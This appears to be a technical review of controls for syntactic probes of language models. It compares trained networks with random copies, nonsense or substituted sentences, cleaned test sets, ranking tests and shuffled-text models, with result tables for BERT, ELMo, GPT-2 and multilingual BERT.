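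BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 split unfamiliar words into smaller pieces, and the probe received only the vector of the first piece. If a model splits "briticists" after "brit", the plural ending is in a later piece. BERT's layers can pass information about the ending back to the first piece, but GPT-2 reads from left to right, so its vector for "brit" contains nothing about the ending. This may account for some of GPT-2's poor result.

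Nonsense sentences also remove grammatical information about particular words. "Enjoyed" normally takes an object, and a model that has learned this can predict one. It can't have learned the same about "povicated". A lower score on the nonsense sentence could therefore mean that the model had learned something about the syntax of "enjoy", which would not count against it.

Replacing words with other real words avoids both problems. Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, did this in five languages. Their program replaces a content word only with a word that occurs elsewhere in the treebank with the same part of speech, the same relation to its head and the same kinds of dependents, so a verb with an object is replaced by another verb that can take one. Other rules correct details such as the choice between "a" and "an". Annotators judged 78% of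 the English sentences grammatical, compared with 36% for an older method that matches parts of speech and inflection but not dependencies.

Arps and colleagues used DepProbe, which produces directed, labelled trees from one linear map for distances and another for relation labels. On English, the share of words with the correct head fell by only 3.6 points for both RoBERTa and GPT-2. These two models had lost about 17 points on average on the Jabberwocky corpus, whose sentences came from the same treebank. Arps and colleagues used smaller versions of the models and a different probe, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the contrast suggests that much of the Jabberwocky loss came from unfamiliar words rather than from missing associations between familiar ones. The scores fell further when they chose replacements by part of speech alone, without regard to a word's usual dependents,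 which fits the idea that the probe benefits from grammatical knowledge about individual words.

Chervenak also used real words but got a much larger drop. He made ten versions of each newspaper sentence by replacing content words with others of the same part of speech and CCG category, then kept the version whose words were least likely to occur together. For example, "The company is being acquired" became "The freezer is being adjourned".

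| Replacement words | Model and probe | Ordinary | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudowords (Hall Maudslay and Cotterell) | BERT-large, perceptron | 78.9 | 67.1 |
| Real words, same dependents (Arps and colleagues) | Multilingual BERT, DepProbe | 74.2 | 70.4 |
| Real words, same dependents (Arps and colleagues) | RoBERTa-base, DepProbe | 70.9 | 67.3 |
| Real words, same dependents (Arps and colleagues) | GPT-2, DepProbe | 53.1 | 49.5 |
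| Real words chosen to be unrelated (Chervenak) | BERT, structural | 76.4 | 52.4 |

The scores from Arps and colleagues require the correct direction, while the others are UUAS.

Grammatical errors in Chervenak's sentences don't seem to explain the 24-point drop. He kept an altered sentence only if a standard parser still produced the original tree. On 68 sentences that two human raters had approved, the score fell almost as much, from 78.2 to 56.6. The reason may be that he deliberately chose unrelated words, whereas Arps and colleagues chose theirs at random. The probe may also matter, but no one has run both probes on both sets of sentences.

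Accuracy fell more on edges between two content words than on edges between a content word and a function word, as one would expect if the probe had been using associations in meaning. But the probe also made errors on some determiners. In one sentence, it stopped linking "a" to the noun after it and linked it to the price before it. A determiner's link to its noun should not depend on whether the sentence makes sense, so the strange wording probably also disturbed the vectors more generally. The distances between them may have changed so much that a matrix B fitted to ordinary sentences no longer worked well.

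Training the probe on altered sentences as well would help separate the two explanations. If the probe then recovered the trees, the vectors must still have contained the syntax, and the original probe had only learned to detect it together with meaning. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell recommend this test but had too few pseudowords to run it. The method of Arps and colleagues can generate any number of altered sentences.

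Nonsense sentences may be a weaker control for newer models, because these models can often work out what they mean. *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) reports that large language models can translate "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair". If a model's vectors contain a guess like this, replacing the words has not removed the meaning.

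### Edge probing and its baselines

The test sets that Ray Choudhury and Kalra examined come mostly from edge probing, a method that Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) introduced in *What do you learn from context?* to put many linguistic tasks into one format. The experimenter marks one or two spans of a sentence, each a word or a phrase, and the probe must predict the label. In "[Atmosphere] is always [fun]", for example, the correct label is "nominal subject". The probe receives only the vectors inside the marked spans, so any information about the other words must come through those vectors. Voita and Titov's comparison in kilobits used tasks of this kind.

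The format makes syntax easier than parsing, since in dependency labelling the two given words often reveal the relation by themselves.

Tenney and colleagues therefore ran the same probe on each model's static vectors as a lexical baseline. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct and the share of true labels that the probe finds.

| Task | ELMo, static | ELMo, full | BERT-large, static | BERT-large, full |
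|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 90.4 | 96.7 | 88.1 | 96.9 |
| Phrase type | 69.1 | 84.6 | 69.0 | 87.0 |
| Dependency label | 80.4 | 93.9 | 80.2 | 95.4 |

They also tested a version of ELMo that kept its static vectors but had random weights in the layers above them, as Voita and Titov later did. Random recurrence accounted for less than 30% of ELMo's improvement over the lexical baseline, and trained weights accounted for the rest.

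Tenney and colleagues also tested a much stronger baseline, adding a small convolutional layer that let the probe read the static vectors of neighbouring words. With one neighbour on each side, the probe made up 72% of the difference between the lexical baseline and full ELMo, averaged over all the tasks. With two, it made up 79% and matched ELMo on phrase types. Unlike a random network, the convolution learns from the labels which neighbours matter. A model can therefore beat a random network by a wide margin with little more than a good record of the adjacent words.

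ELMo's advantage over the random and convolutional baselines was clearest for words far apart. Its F1 on dependency labels was only 7 points lower for words with eight others between them than for adjacent words, while the baselines' scores fell rapidly with distance. This is some of the better evidence that ELMo learned from training to encode more than nearby words, although the task was to label dependencies rather than find them.

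### Removing the items that a probe can memorise

Edge-probing test sets repeat much of their training data. If "the" and "dog" occur in training as determiner and noun, a probe can label the same pair in the test set by looking it up. Ray Choudhury and Kalra measured this overlap in 17 test sets and removed the items that can be labeled correctly by lookup. They did not retrain the probes. The encoders were BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, each used once with trained weights and once with all weights random.

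They define a memorisable item as one that occurs in the training data with a single label, and count 97.1% of the test words for part-of-speech tagging on the Penn Treebank as memorisable. That count is too high for the definition. If so many words had only one tag, guessing each word's most frequent tag would be right about 97% of the time, but Zhang and Bowman got 89.9% that way on the same treebank. The count probably includes every word that occurs in training with the correct tag, even if it also has other tags there.

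The table shows their results for BERT with an MLP probe on the Penn Treebank. They published the accuracies on the cleaned sets and the percentage drops, which together give the accuracies on the full sets. The last column gives the share of the random network's errors that trained BERT avoids.

| Task | Test set | Trained | Random | Gap | Errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Full | 97.1 | 82.9 | 14 | 83% |
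| Part of speech | Cleaned (97.1% removed) | 84.3 | 48.8 | 35 | 69% |
| Dependency label | Full | 93.1 | 65.2 | 28 | 80% |
| Dependency label | Cleaned (62.2% removed) | 86.9 | 44.1 | 43 | 76% |
| Dependency edge | Full | 90.1 | 82.2 | 8 | 44% |
| Dependency edge | Cleaned (68.0% removed) | 86.7 | 80.1 | 7 | 33% |

The gap in points between trained and random encoders grows considerably for tags and dependency labels. With a linear probe, it nearly doubles on tags, from 31 points to 59. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that the similar scores of trained and random encoders in earlier work came largely from the test sets, and that a simple probe can show the difference once the memorisable items are removed.

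The first part of this conclusion is reasonable, but the cleaned scores overstate the benefit of training. The procedure removes the items that lookup gets right, so a probe that depends on lookup is bound to do badly on the rest. For tags, only about 1,600 of 56,684 test words remain, and they are a poor sample of ordinary text. If the count works as suggested above, they either never occur in training or occur there with a tag that is wrong for the test sentence.

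The random network also has a particular disadvantage on new words because its word vectors are random too. A control like Proj0, which keeps the trained word vectors, would remove this disadvantage, but the study did not include one.

The growth of the gap also depends on the scale, since the share of errors that training avoids falls on all three tasks.

The dependency-edge task is closest to finding a tree, since the probe must decide whether two given words are linked, as about half of the pairs are. The gap between trained and random BERT was small before cleaning, and cleaning did not widen it. With a linear probe, trained BERT scored 64.5 on the cleaned set and random BERT 63.1. But this is probably weak evidence about BERT, because Ray Choudhury and Kalra average the vectors of the two words before the probe receives them. A linear function of an average can only add up a separate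 score for each word, so it can't check whether the two words fit together, as the structural probe does by squaring the difference between their vectors.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra also argue that their result makes description length unnecessary for large datasets. They cite an approximation in which a probe with p parameters, trained on n labels, takes about (p/2) log n bits to describe. That number is the same for a trained and a random encoder, so only the probe's fit to the labels could differ, and accuracy already reflects that.

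However, the approximation does not suit these probes. For a linear probe from ELMo's 1,024 numbers to 45 tags, with 950,000 labels, it gives about 460 kilobits. Voita and Titov encoded a larger probe and all the labels together in only 84 kilobits. Evidently, most of a probe's weights can be imprecise or absent, and the number of weights it needs depends on the representation.

### How the mix of test items sets the gap

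The gap between a trained model and a control is an average over the items in the test set. If m is the share of memorisable items, then

overall gap = m × gap on memorisable items + (1 − m) × gap on the rest

For dependency labels on the Penn Treebank, the memorisable share of test items, m, is 0.62. The gap is 28 points overall and 43 on the other items, so it must be about 19 on the memorisable ones. With the same networks and probes, the overall gap would be about 21 points on a test set with 90% memorisable items and about 41 on one with 10%.

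Nonsense sentences change the gap in a different way, by removing information about which words go together. That information helps BERT on many of the same edges, but Path and Majority never use it, so their scores don't fall and BERT's lead shrinks. The lead on ordinary text therefore includes whatever BERT has learned about which words go together. Researchers interested only in syntax may want to exclude this, but those studying how the model represents real sentences may not.

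Scoring different kinds of item separately is therefore more informative than reporting a single gap. Ray Choudhury and Kalra's split shows where a probe can rely on memory, Chervenak's comparison of content and function words shows where associations in meaning may help, and Tenney and colleagues' distance curve shows where neighbouring words are no longer enough.

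## Randomly initialised transformers as the comparison

A random LSTM is a poor control for BERT and the GPT models, which have no recurrence. A copy of the same transformer with random weights is a closer match. Researchers can randomise all of the weights or only some, and each version isolates a different part of what training added.

### Which weights to randomise

A transformer starts with an embedding layer, which gives each word piece a static vector. BERT adds another vector for the word piece's position. A stack of blocks then transforms these vectors. Each block has an attention step, which passes information between word pieces, and a small neural network that processes each word piece separately.

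| Control | What it keeps from training | What the gap to the trained model measures |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Nothing | Everything training added, including knowledge about individual words |
| Random blocks | Word and position vectors | The training of the blocks, which combine the words |
| One random block | All layers below that block | The training of that block |
| Earlier checkpoint (weights saved during training) | Whatever the model had learned by then | The training after that point |

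Ray Choudhury and Kalra randomised all of BERT's weights, whereas random blocks over trained embeddings are the counterpart of Proj0.

*Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Difference in Multilingual BERT* (2022) used two baselines for recovering grammatical relations, the model's own input layer and a copy without pre-trained weights. The trained model's seventh and eighth layers did best, clearly beating both. However, neither baseline has both trained word vectors and mixing between words, because the input layer lacks the mixing and the untrained copy lacks the trained vectors. A copy that keeps the trained word vectors but has random transformer blocks has both, so it is a stricter test.

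*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists random rotations of the vectors as a possible control. These cannot work for the structural probe. If Q is a rotation, the probe can replace its matrix B with BQᵀ and get exactly the same distances as before:

‖BQᵀ(Qhᵢ − Qhⱼ)‖² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

A rotation is a useful control only for claims about individual coordinates, such as that one neuron responds to verbs.

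The distribution of the random weights matters too. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared trained and random versions of the Pythia language models. They used sparse autoencoders, which express each vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. They had a language model describe what activates each direction, then scored how well the descriptions fit. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random models.

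Heap and colleagues tested Pythia with its weights from before training and with weights randomly redrawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. The redrawn versions resembled the trained model more closely, perhaps because the overall size of the weights changes during training. If the same holds for probes, training would look more important when the control uses the original starting weights than when it uses redrawn ones.

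Random blocks can also do useful computation. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) trained only the input and output embeddings of random transformers, and the models could then perform a range of tasks. A control that keeps the trained model's embeddings may use less of this capacity, because those embeddings were trained with different blocks.

### What random attention does to a word's vector

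In simplified form, the attention step gives word i the new vector

hᵢ′ = hᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼVhⱼ

where V is a matrix and aᵢⱼ is the weight that word i gives to word j. The weights for each i add up to 1, and they come from scores that the block computes with further matrices. If all these matrices are random and small, the scores are close to zero, and each of the n words gets a weight of about 1/n. Every word then receives the same average, m:

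hᵢ′ = hᵢ + m

The structural probe subtracts one word's vector from another's, so m cancels out and hᵢ′ − hⱼ′ = hᵢ − hⱼ. The difference therefore contains no information about the context from the attention step. The probe can still use each word's identity and position to learn that nearby words are often linked.

A random LSTM gives more weight to recent words, so its mixture of the input words differs from one word to the next. Larger random weights would make a random transformer's attention uneven, but a transformer like BERT would still have no built-in preference for nearby words.

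### Multilingual BERT in eleven languages

Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, ran the structural probe on a version of BERT-base trained on text in 104 languages. They trained and tested the probe on treebanks from Universal Dependencies, a project that annotates many languages under one scheme. Their random control keeps the trained word-piece and position vectors but redraws the weights of the attention layers from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. The table gives UUAS for the trained and random models, with the difference in the last column.

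| Language | Linear chain | Random | Trained | Trained − random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 57.1 | 49.8 | 72.8 | 23.0 |
| Chinese | 44.2 | 41.1 | 66.3 | 25.2 |
| Czech | 45.4 | 57.3 | 83.7 | 26.4 |
| English | 41.5 | 57.4 | 80.1 | 22.7 |
| Farsi | 52.6 | 43.2 | 70.7 | 27.5 |
| Finnish | 50.1 | 54.9 | 76.3 | 21.4 |
| French | 46.4 | 61.2 | 81.3 | 20.1 |
| German | 42.8 | 55.2 | 83.4 | 28.2 |
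| Indonesian | 55.2 | 53.2 | 74.4 | 21.2 |
| Latvian | 47.0 | 53.0 | 77.1 | 24.1 |
| Spanish | 44.6 | 55.3 | 79.4 | 24.1 |
| Average | 47.9 | 52.9 | 76.8 | 23.9 |

The trained model leads its random copy by 20 to 28 points in every language. Its lead over the chain varies much more, from 15.7 points in Arabic to 40.6 in German, because the share of edges between neighbouring words differs between languages. Comparing the model with the chain alone would suggest that it had learned far more syntax in German than in Arabic, but the comparison with the random copy suggests only a small difference.

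In Arabic, Chinese, Farsi and Indonesian, the random copy has a lower UUAS than the chain. The probe had the words' positions and could in principle have reproduced the chain, so it did not reach the highest UUAS that the vectors allow. This may be because it is trained to fit all the distances in the tree. On distance correlation, the random copy scores higher than the chain in all eleven languages, averaging 0.65 against 0.55. The trained model averages 0.82.

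In English, the random copy achieves 41% of the trained model's lead over the chain, close to the 39% of ELMo1's lead that Proj0 achieved on the Penn Treebank. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the treebanks and word vectors differ as well as the networks. On distance correlation, the random transformer achieves 37% and Proj0 achieved 60%, which might be expected if random recurrence better records which words are near each other.

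Chi and colleagues found that the randomly initialised copy scores about the same at every layer, whereas the trained model does best at layers 7 and 8, so the rise towards the middle layers comes from training. In Zhang and Bowman's LSTM, by contrast, the first layer was better than the second even without training.

The flat scores also suggest that the random blocks add little to the word and position vectors they receive. Testing the input layer alone would settle this. Chi and colleagues left out static embeddings because Hewitt and Manning had found them a weak baseline, but that finding came from ELMo's static layer, which, unlike BERT's input, contains no position information.

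### A probe that has never seen the language

The comparison so far doesn't show how much the probe learned from each treebank. Chi and colleagues addressed this by training a probe on ten of the languages and testing it on the eleventh. The average UUAS was 70.4, which was 17.5 points above the random copy, even though the random copy's probe had been trained on the test language. The transferred probe beat both baselines in every language, by margins ranging from 7.1 points in Chinese to 20.7 in Latvian.

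This makes it unlikely that the trained model's lead comes mainly from a probe memorising facts about one language. A probe could still learn general rules that carry over to other languages, such as linking a determiner to a nearby noun, and related languages share many word pieces. Transferring a probe trained on the random copy in the same way would show how much such rules contribute.

Chi and colleagues also tested whether the probe depends on word order. They trained probes on languages where adjectives nearly always come before the noun, such as English and German, and tested them on French, which has both orders. The probes recovered 84% of the edges for French adjectives before the noun and 86% for those after it. A rule that attaches an adjective to the next word would fail on adjectives that follow the noun. But an adjective is usually next to its noun in either order, so a probe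 that links neighbours would recover many of these edges.

### The dead salmon

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, activity at some points in the salmon's brain appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs.

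The error was to test many points without correcting for their number. Testing 10,000 points of noise at the 5% level produces about 500 false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the effect with a fully random BERT and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the main directions of variation in the model's vectors correlated with review sentiment at the 5% level, without correction.

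The paper notes that a standard correction removes that result. It is more concerned with effects that are well above chance but no larger than a random network would produce. For example, a probe on the random BERT predicts sentiment better than chance, and no correction will remove this effect because it is real. Reviews contain words like "awful", and the random BERT's representations still carry information about those words.

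The salmon analogy is therefore imperfect. The analysis of the salmon found only noise, because its brain held no information about the photographs, whereas a random network's vectors do hold information about the sentence. The mistake with the network is to attribute that information to training.

### A test against many random copies

The paper turns the comparison into a significance test. One makes B random copies of the model, trains the same kind of probe on each, and calculates

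p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained model) / (B + 1)

If training made no difference to the score, the trained model's score would be one more draw from the same distribution as the scores of the B randomly initialised networks. Each of the B + 1 networks would be equally likely to score highest, so the trained model would do so with probability 1/(B + 1), which is the smallest p-value the test can give.

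| Random copies | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| 5 | 1/6 ≈ 0.17 |
| 19 | 1/20 = 0.05 |
| 20 | 1/21 ≈ 0.048 |
| 100 | 1/101 ≈ 0.0099 |

Suppose 19 random copies have UUAS scores between 50 and 56. A trained model that scores 77 and one that scores 57 both get p = 1/20 = 0.05, because each beats all the copies. If one copy had reached 58, the second model's p-value would double to 2/20 = 0.10. The p-value depends only on the trained model's rank, so papers have to report the size of the gap separately.

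*Learning to Read Out* (2026), which probed word categories at 32 checkpoints of a small Pythia model, had the same limit, though its controls were shuffled labels and random categories rather than random networks. With 20 shuffles, a result passed at the 5% level only if it beat all 20, and the paper treats the test as a check for confounds.

Testing every layer requires more copies. A Bonferroni correction for the 12 layers of BERT-base divides the threshold by 12, to 1/240, which takes at least 239 copies. Comparing the trained model's best layer with the best layer of each copy needs fewer copies because it is a single test. It also selects the layer in the same way for the trained and random networks.

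The copies need no training, but each one requires a run over the probing data and a new probe. This takes little compute for BERT but more for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

### Sentiment, parts of speech and geography

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random copies in each. For sentiment, the probes received the average vector of each of 1,000 film-review sentences. Every layer of trained BERT was far better than guessing, but none was significantly better than the random copies at the 5% level, meaning that at least five of the 100 copies matched or beat each layer. The effect grew towards the later layers, however, and the probes were probably too noisy to detect a modest benefit, because they had only about 900 training sentences for vectors of 768 numbers.

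The second task was part-of-speech tagging on 500 sentences of news text. Again, all the layers did well compared with a majority baseline. Only the middle layers remained significant when compared with the random copies, and the effects were much smaller. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack information about parts of speech. Much of that information is available from the word vectors and is still present after they pass through random layers.

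This result is hard to reconcile with Zhang and Bowman's, where a trained LSTM beat an untrained one by 20 points with only about 400 labelled sentences. The two studies used different networks, texts and probes. One would need to run both random networks on the same sentences to find out which difference matters.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. For this task, the copies had randomly initialised blocks but kept the trained embeddings.

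The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which was about 100 standard deviations above guessing. After all the random blocks, R² was still about 0.38. The trained model's final layers beat the random copies by about 25 standard deviations, so training the blocks did help. But anyone who compared those layers only with guessing would have credited the blocks with geographic information that was already in the embeddings.

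Even the comparison with random blocks may overstate what the trained blocks contribute. Random blocks lose some of the information in the embeddings, which lowers R² by 0.07. Blocks that passed the embeddings through unchanged would therefore score 0.07 higher than random blocks without computing anything about geography. To show that the trained blocks add information, a probe on their output must also score higher than a probe on the model's own embeddings.

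The gap of 25 standard deviations could still be small in absolute terms, because all the copies shared the same embeddings and their scores probably varied little.

### Why one random copy is not enough

Two studies from outside language show how close a random network can come to a trained one and how much random networks can differ from each other. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2026) probed a model that designs molecules step by step. A linear probe predicted drug-likeness with an R² of 0.586 from the trained model and 0.581 from an untrained copy, and training added at most 0.036 on any of eleven properties. The study used only one untrained copy. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) compared two random copies of each of several models of brain-wave recordings. The two copies' scores differed by 0.030 on average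 and by 0.115 at most, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 0.005 gap in the first study could therefore easily have had the opposite sign with a different untrained copy.

A single random control can mislead in language models too. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) disabled particular attention heads to test whether they matter, and disabled random sets of heads as a control. In the billion-parameter Pythia model, the original random set gave a value of 36.05%, compared with 4.05% when no heads were disabled. Eight other random sets averaged 8.02%, and none exceeded 28.30%.

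Hewitt and Manning reported only one score for Proj0, and Chi and colleagues reported only one for the random copy in each language, so the ranking test could not give either result a p-value below 0.5. The result for multilingual BERT is still convincing, because its smallest lead is 20 points and the scores of random copies would have to vary enormously to close that gap. The largest difference in the EEG study corresponds to 11.5 points, although that study used other models and metrics.

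Small gaps are much less reliable. On Ray Choudhury and Kalra's cleaned dependency-edge test, trained BERT beat randomly initialised BERT by only 1.4 points with a linear probe, and another random initialisation might score higher than the trained model.

### Is a random network too easy to beat?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls the removal of such artefacts "a low bar". The test's null hypothesis is that training made no difference to the probe's score, which few people believe of BERT. A model that had learned only which words are common, or which tend to occur together, might well beat every random copy, so rejecting the null hypothesis doesn't show that a model has learned syntax.

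The test is still useful because some results fail it. Without random copies for comparison, the sentiment probes would have looked like strong evidence about BERT, and the molecule probes like evidence of learned chemistry. But failing the test doesn't show that a model learned nothing. As A S and colleagues point out, only the trained version of their model generates good molecules, so the probes must have missed what training changed.

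For syntax, the objection applies more to the interpretation of the results than to the results themselves. Multilingual BERT beats the baseline by more than 20 points in every language, which is too large a gap to dismiss. But part of that gap could come from a better record of the neighbouring words and their categories, as Kunz and Kuhlmann argued for ELMo and English BERT.

A stricter control should keep everything except the structure being tested. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) tried this with models of gene activity. Its weakest control shuffled the numbers in the genes' vectors. A stronger one shuffled the labels for which genes regulate each other, but only among pairs of genes with similar levels of joint activity. Many findings that looked convincing under the weaker controls disappeared under the stronger ones. A similar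 control for dependency trees would compare only word pairs with the same parts of speech and the same distance apart.

A network trained on something else can also serve as the baseline in place of a random one. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* used a baseline with the same architecture as one of its speech models, trained for 100,000 steps on 900 hours of non-speech sounds. This baseline has learned to process audio, so general acoustic skill cannot explain a speech model's advantage over it. For text, the closest equivalent is a model trained on shuffled sentences.

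An early checkpoint of the same model is easier to obtain. It may already have learned a good deal about individual words and common word pairs, so it is harder to beat than a random network. But it may also have learned some syntax, and the gap between it and the finished model would then understate how much syntax the finished model has learned.

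## Controls for syntactic probes on recent language models

Hewitt and Manning designed the structural probe for ELMo and BERT. Since 2025, several groups have applied it to models with billions of parameters, most of which predict text from left to right. These groups have relied less on untrained networks than on other controls, such as the model's vectors without a trained probe, sentences generated from templates, or a model trained on shuffled text. Some have also compared probe results with the model's behavior on tasks that require grammar.

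### A baseline without a trained probe

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, trained structural probes on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, using 11,827 sentences of parsed web text. They also tested the polar probe, an extension that reads the type and direction of a grammatical relation from the angle of the difference between two words' vectors.

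One of their baselines is a noisy version of the linear chain, which adds a small random amount to the number of words between each pair. Another uses the model's vectors without any transformation, so the predicted distance is ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², which is equivalent to a structural probe whose matrix B is the identity.

The untransformed vectors keep the language model's training but involve no trained probe, whereas a control like Proj0 keeps the probe's training but randomises the recurrent network. The gap between the trained probe and the untransformed vectors therefore measures what the probe learned from the treebank, which may be which directions in the vectors encode syntax, or rules of thumb about English. The gap doesn't show how much syntax the language model learned in training.

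Both probes recovered syntactic edges far more accurately than the baselines overall, but their accuracy varied a lot between edges. In ordinary text, accuracy fell as the two linked words got further apart and as the head got deeper in the tree. For heads at depth ten, the probes did about as well as the untransformed vectors. Few web sentences have trees that deep, so this result probably rests on a small number of edges.

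How predictable the linked words were to the language model made little difference. Diego-Simón and colleagues take this to suggest that probes should generalise better to nonsensical sentences than to sentences with long or deep dependencies. That is hard to reconcile with the 24-point drop Chervenak found when he replaced content words with unrelated ones. One surprising word probably disturbs an otherwise normal sentence much less than making all its content words unrelated to one another.

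### Sentences that separate distance from depth

Distance and depth tend to go together in ordinary text. To separate them, Diego-Simón and colleagues generated 80,000 sentences from templates and checked whether the probe found the edge between a subject and its verb. The templates included:

- adverbs as fillers: "The mouse quickly and silently moves"
- prepositional phrases: "The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves"
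- centre embedding: "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves"
- right branching: "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves"

Fillers move the subject away from its verb without adding another noun that the probe could confuse with the subject. The two words are still one edge apart in the tree, but by a distance of three words the probes' accuracy had fallen by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

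In the centre-embedded sentences, the innermost subject and verb ("fox protects") are adjacent however deeply they are nested. The untransformed vectors recovered this edge as well as the trained probes did, so success on adjacent words shows very little about a probe. The probes did better on the inner pairs than on the outer ones, although the inner pairs are deeper in the tree, so distance seems to matter more than depth. Depth still has some effect of its own. In the right-branching sentences, where the distance from subject to verb is constant, accuracy declined with depth, though it rose somewhat for the last clause.

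A prepositional phrase can put a noun other than the subject next to the verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet are big", where the subject is "keys" but "cabinet" is nearer the verb. With just one such phrase, the polar probe produced more wrong parses than correct ones. It often linked the verb to both nouns. Since a tree cannot contain a loop, the extra edge displaced a correct one inside the phrase.

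The intervening noun caused more probe errors when it had the same number as the subject, so that the verb agreed with both. Earlier studies of language models' predictions found the opposite effect, where a matching noun made the model more confident of the right verb form. The same noun can therefore help the model predict the verb but mislead the probe, so a wrong edge from the probe doesn't mean that the model has failed to identify the subject.

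This problem affected BERT-large less. In BERT, the vectors for "keys" and the verb can both record the link between the two words, whereas in a left-to-right model only the verb's vector can, because the vector for "keys" is complete before the model reaches the verb.

### Where the preference for neighbours comes from

Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several causes. Most edges in the probe's training data link adjacent words, the models may encode syntax in a form that a linear probe distorts, and the models may not encode some of the structure at all.

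The first cause follows from the structural probe's training objective, which is to minimise the absolute error in tree distance. When the vectors leave the distance between two words uncertain, the best prediction is the median distance for similar pairs. In English treebanks, 40% to 50% of neighbouring words are linked, so their median distance is very small, while words far apart are seldom linked and have a larger median. Favouring links between neighbours is therefore sensible on ordinary text, but it fails on templates designed to make long links common.

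Diego-Simón and colleagues propose training probes on controlled sentences as well. If these probes found the long links, the vectors may have contained the information all along, or the probes may have learned the template, for instance that the first noun goes with the last verb. Ruling out the second explanation would require training a probe in the same way on a random copy of the model.

### Which grammatical relations a probe recovers

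Vigneaux and colleagues calculated the share of edges that the structural probe recovers for each of 42 grammatical relations. They tested BERT-base, two newer models of the same kind (DeBERTa-v3-base and ModernBERT-base) and two left-to-right models (GPT-2-base and GPT-J-6B).

Passive auxiliary verbs and fixed expressions such as "up to" were among the easiest relations. Adverbial clauses were among the hardest, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven", where the edge runs from "burned" to "forgot". Frequency doesn't explain the difference, since the treebank has nearly as many adverbial clauses as passive auxiliaries.

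Two properties of a relation predict most of the variation, namely how far apart its words are and how varied its heads are. For BERT-base, the fitted equation is

recovery rate = 1.045 − 0.252m + 0.163s − 0.082H

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the distance, and H measures the variety of the heads. The equation accounts for 74% of the variance between relations. With natural logarithms, doubling every distance adds 0.69 to m and lowers the predicted rate by about 17 points. The coefficient of s is positive because, for a given mean, a wider spread usually means more short edges.

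H is a version of entropy that counts similar words as partly the same:

H = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ Σᵧ Z(x, y) p(y)

Here p(x) is the share of the relation's edges that have x as their head, and Z(x, y) is the similarity of the fastText vectors of x and y, from 0 to 1. If a relation has two equally common heads with a similarity of 0, H is 1 bit. If their similarity is 0.8, H is −log₂(0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.15 bits. Each additional bit of H lowers the predicted rate by about 8 points. The three coefficients have the same signs in all five models, although the one for s is not significant in ModernBERT.

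Vigneaux and colleagues interpret the effect of H as a limit on how abstractly language models represent syntax, since a fully abstract representation of "object of" would work equally well for any verb. But the effect could also come from the probe. It uses a single matrix B to put every head at the right distance from its dependents, which is harder when the heads have very different vectors. Fitting the same equation to a random copy of BERT would help decide between these explanations. If varied heads lowered the recovery rate there too, the effect would not be evidence about what BERT learned.

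Other results are hard to explain by a preference for neighbours. In BERT-base, the recovery rate for clausal complements, as in "I think he needs cookies", hardly falls with distance, even though these edges cover a wider range of distances than those of any other relation. Deeper layers are also better at recovering long edges. This improvement with depth probably comes from training, because Chi and colleagues found that a random copy of multilingual BERT scores about the same at every layer.

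### Models trained on shuffled sentences

A model with the same architecture and amount of training, but trained on sentences whose words are in random order, is a stricter control than an untrained network. The sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food" might become "store was the of who food ran the chef to out". A model trained on such text can still learn that "chef" and "food" occur together and that "ran" often appears with "to", but it cannot learn that a subject usually comes before its verb or that "the" comes before its noun.

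The gap between the normal model and the shuffled one thus excludes general word knowledge and co-occurrence, both of which contribute to the gap between the normal model and a random network. It is still an imperfect measure of syntax. Models also learn fixed phrases like "as well as" from word order, which inflates the gap, and some clues to structure survive shuffling, which shrinks it.

In *Linking artificial and human neural representations of language*, Gauthier and Levy (2019) give an example of such a clue. If "ranch", "rancher" and "dressing" occur in the same sentence, one can guess that "ranch" modifies "dressing" without knowing the word order.

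Researchers studying which language models best match brain scans of people reading sentences wanted a version of BERT with less syntax, so they trained the finished model further on text with the words shuffled within each sentence or paragraph. Its score on a structural probe fell steadily but stayed well above that of GloVe's static vectors. The trees from GloVe mostly linked identical or related words, while those from the retrained BERT linked nearby words more accurately.

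The remaining score could have two sources. This further training lasted only 250 steps of 32 examples each, so the model may have kept some of the syntax it had learned from normal text. BERT's input also contains position vectors, which GloVe lacks, and a probe can beat GloVe just by using them to link neighbouring words. Comparing the scrambled model with the linear chain would have been more informative than comparing it with GloVe.

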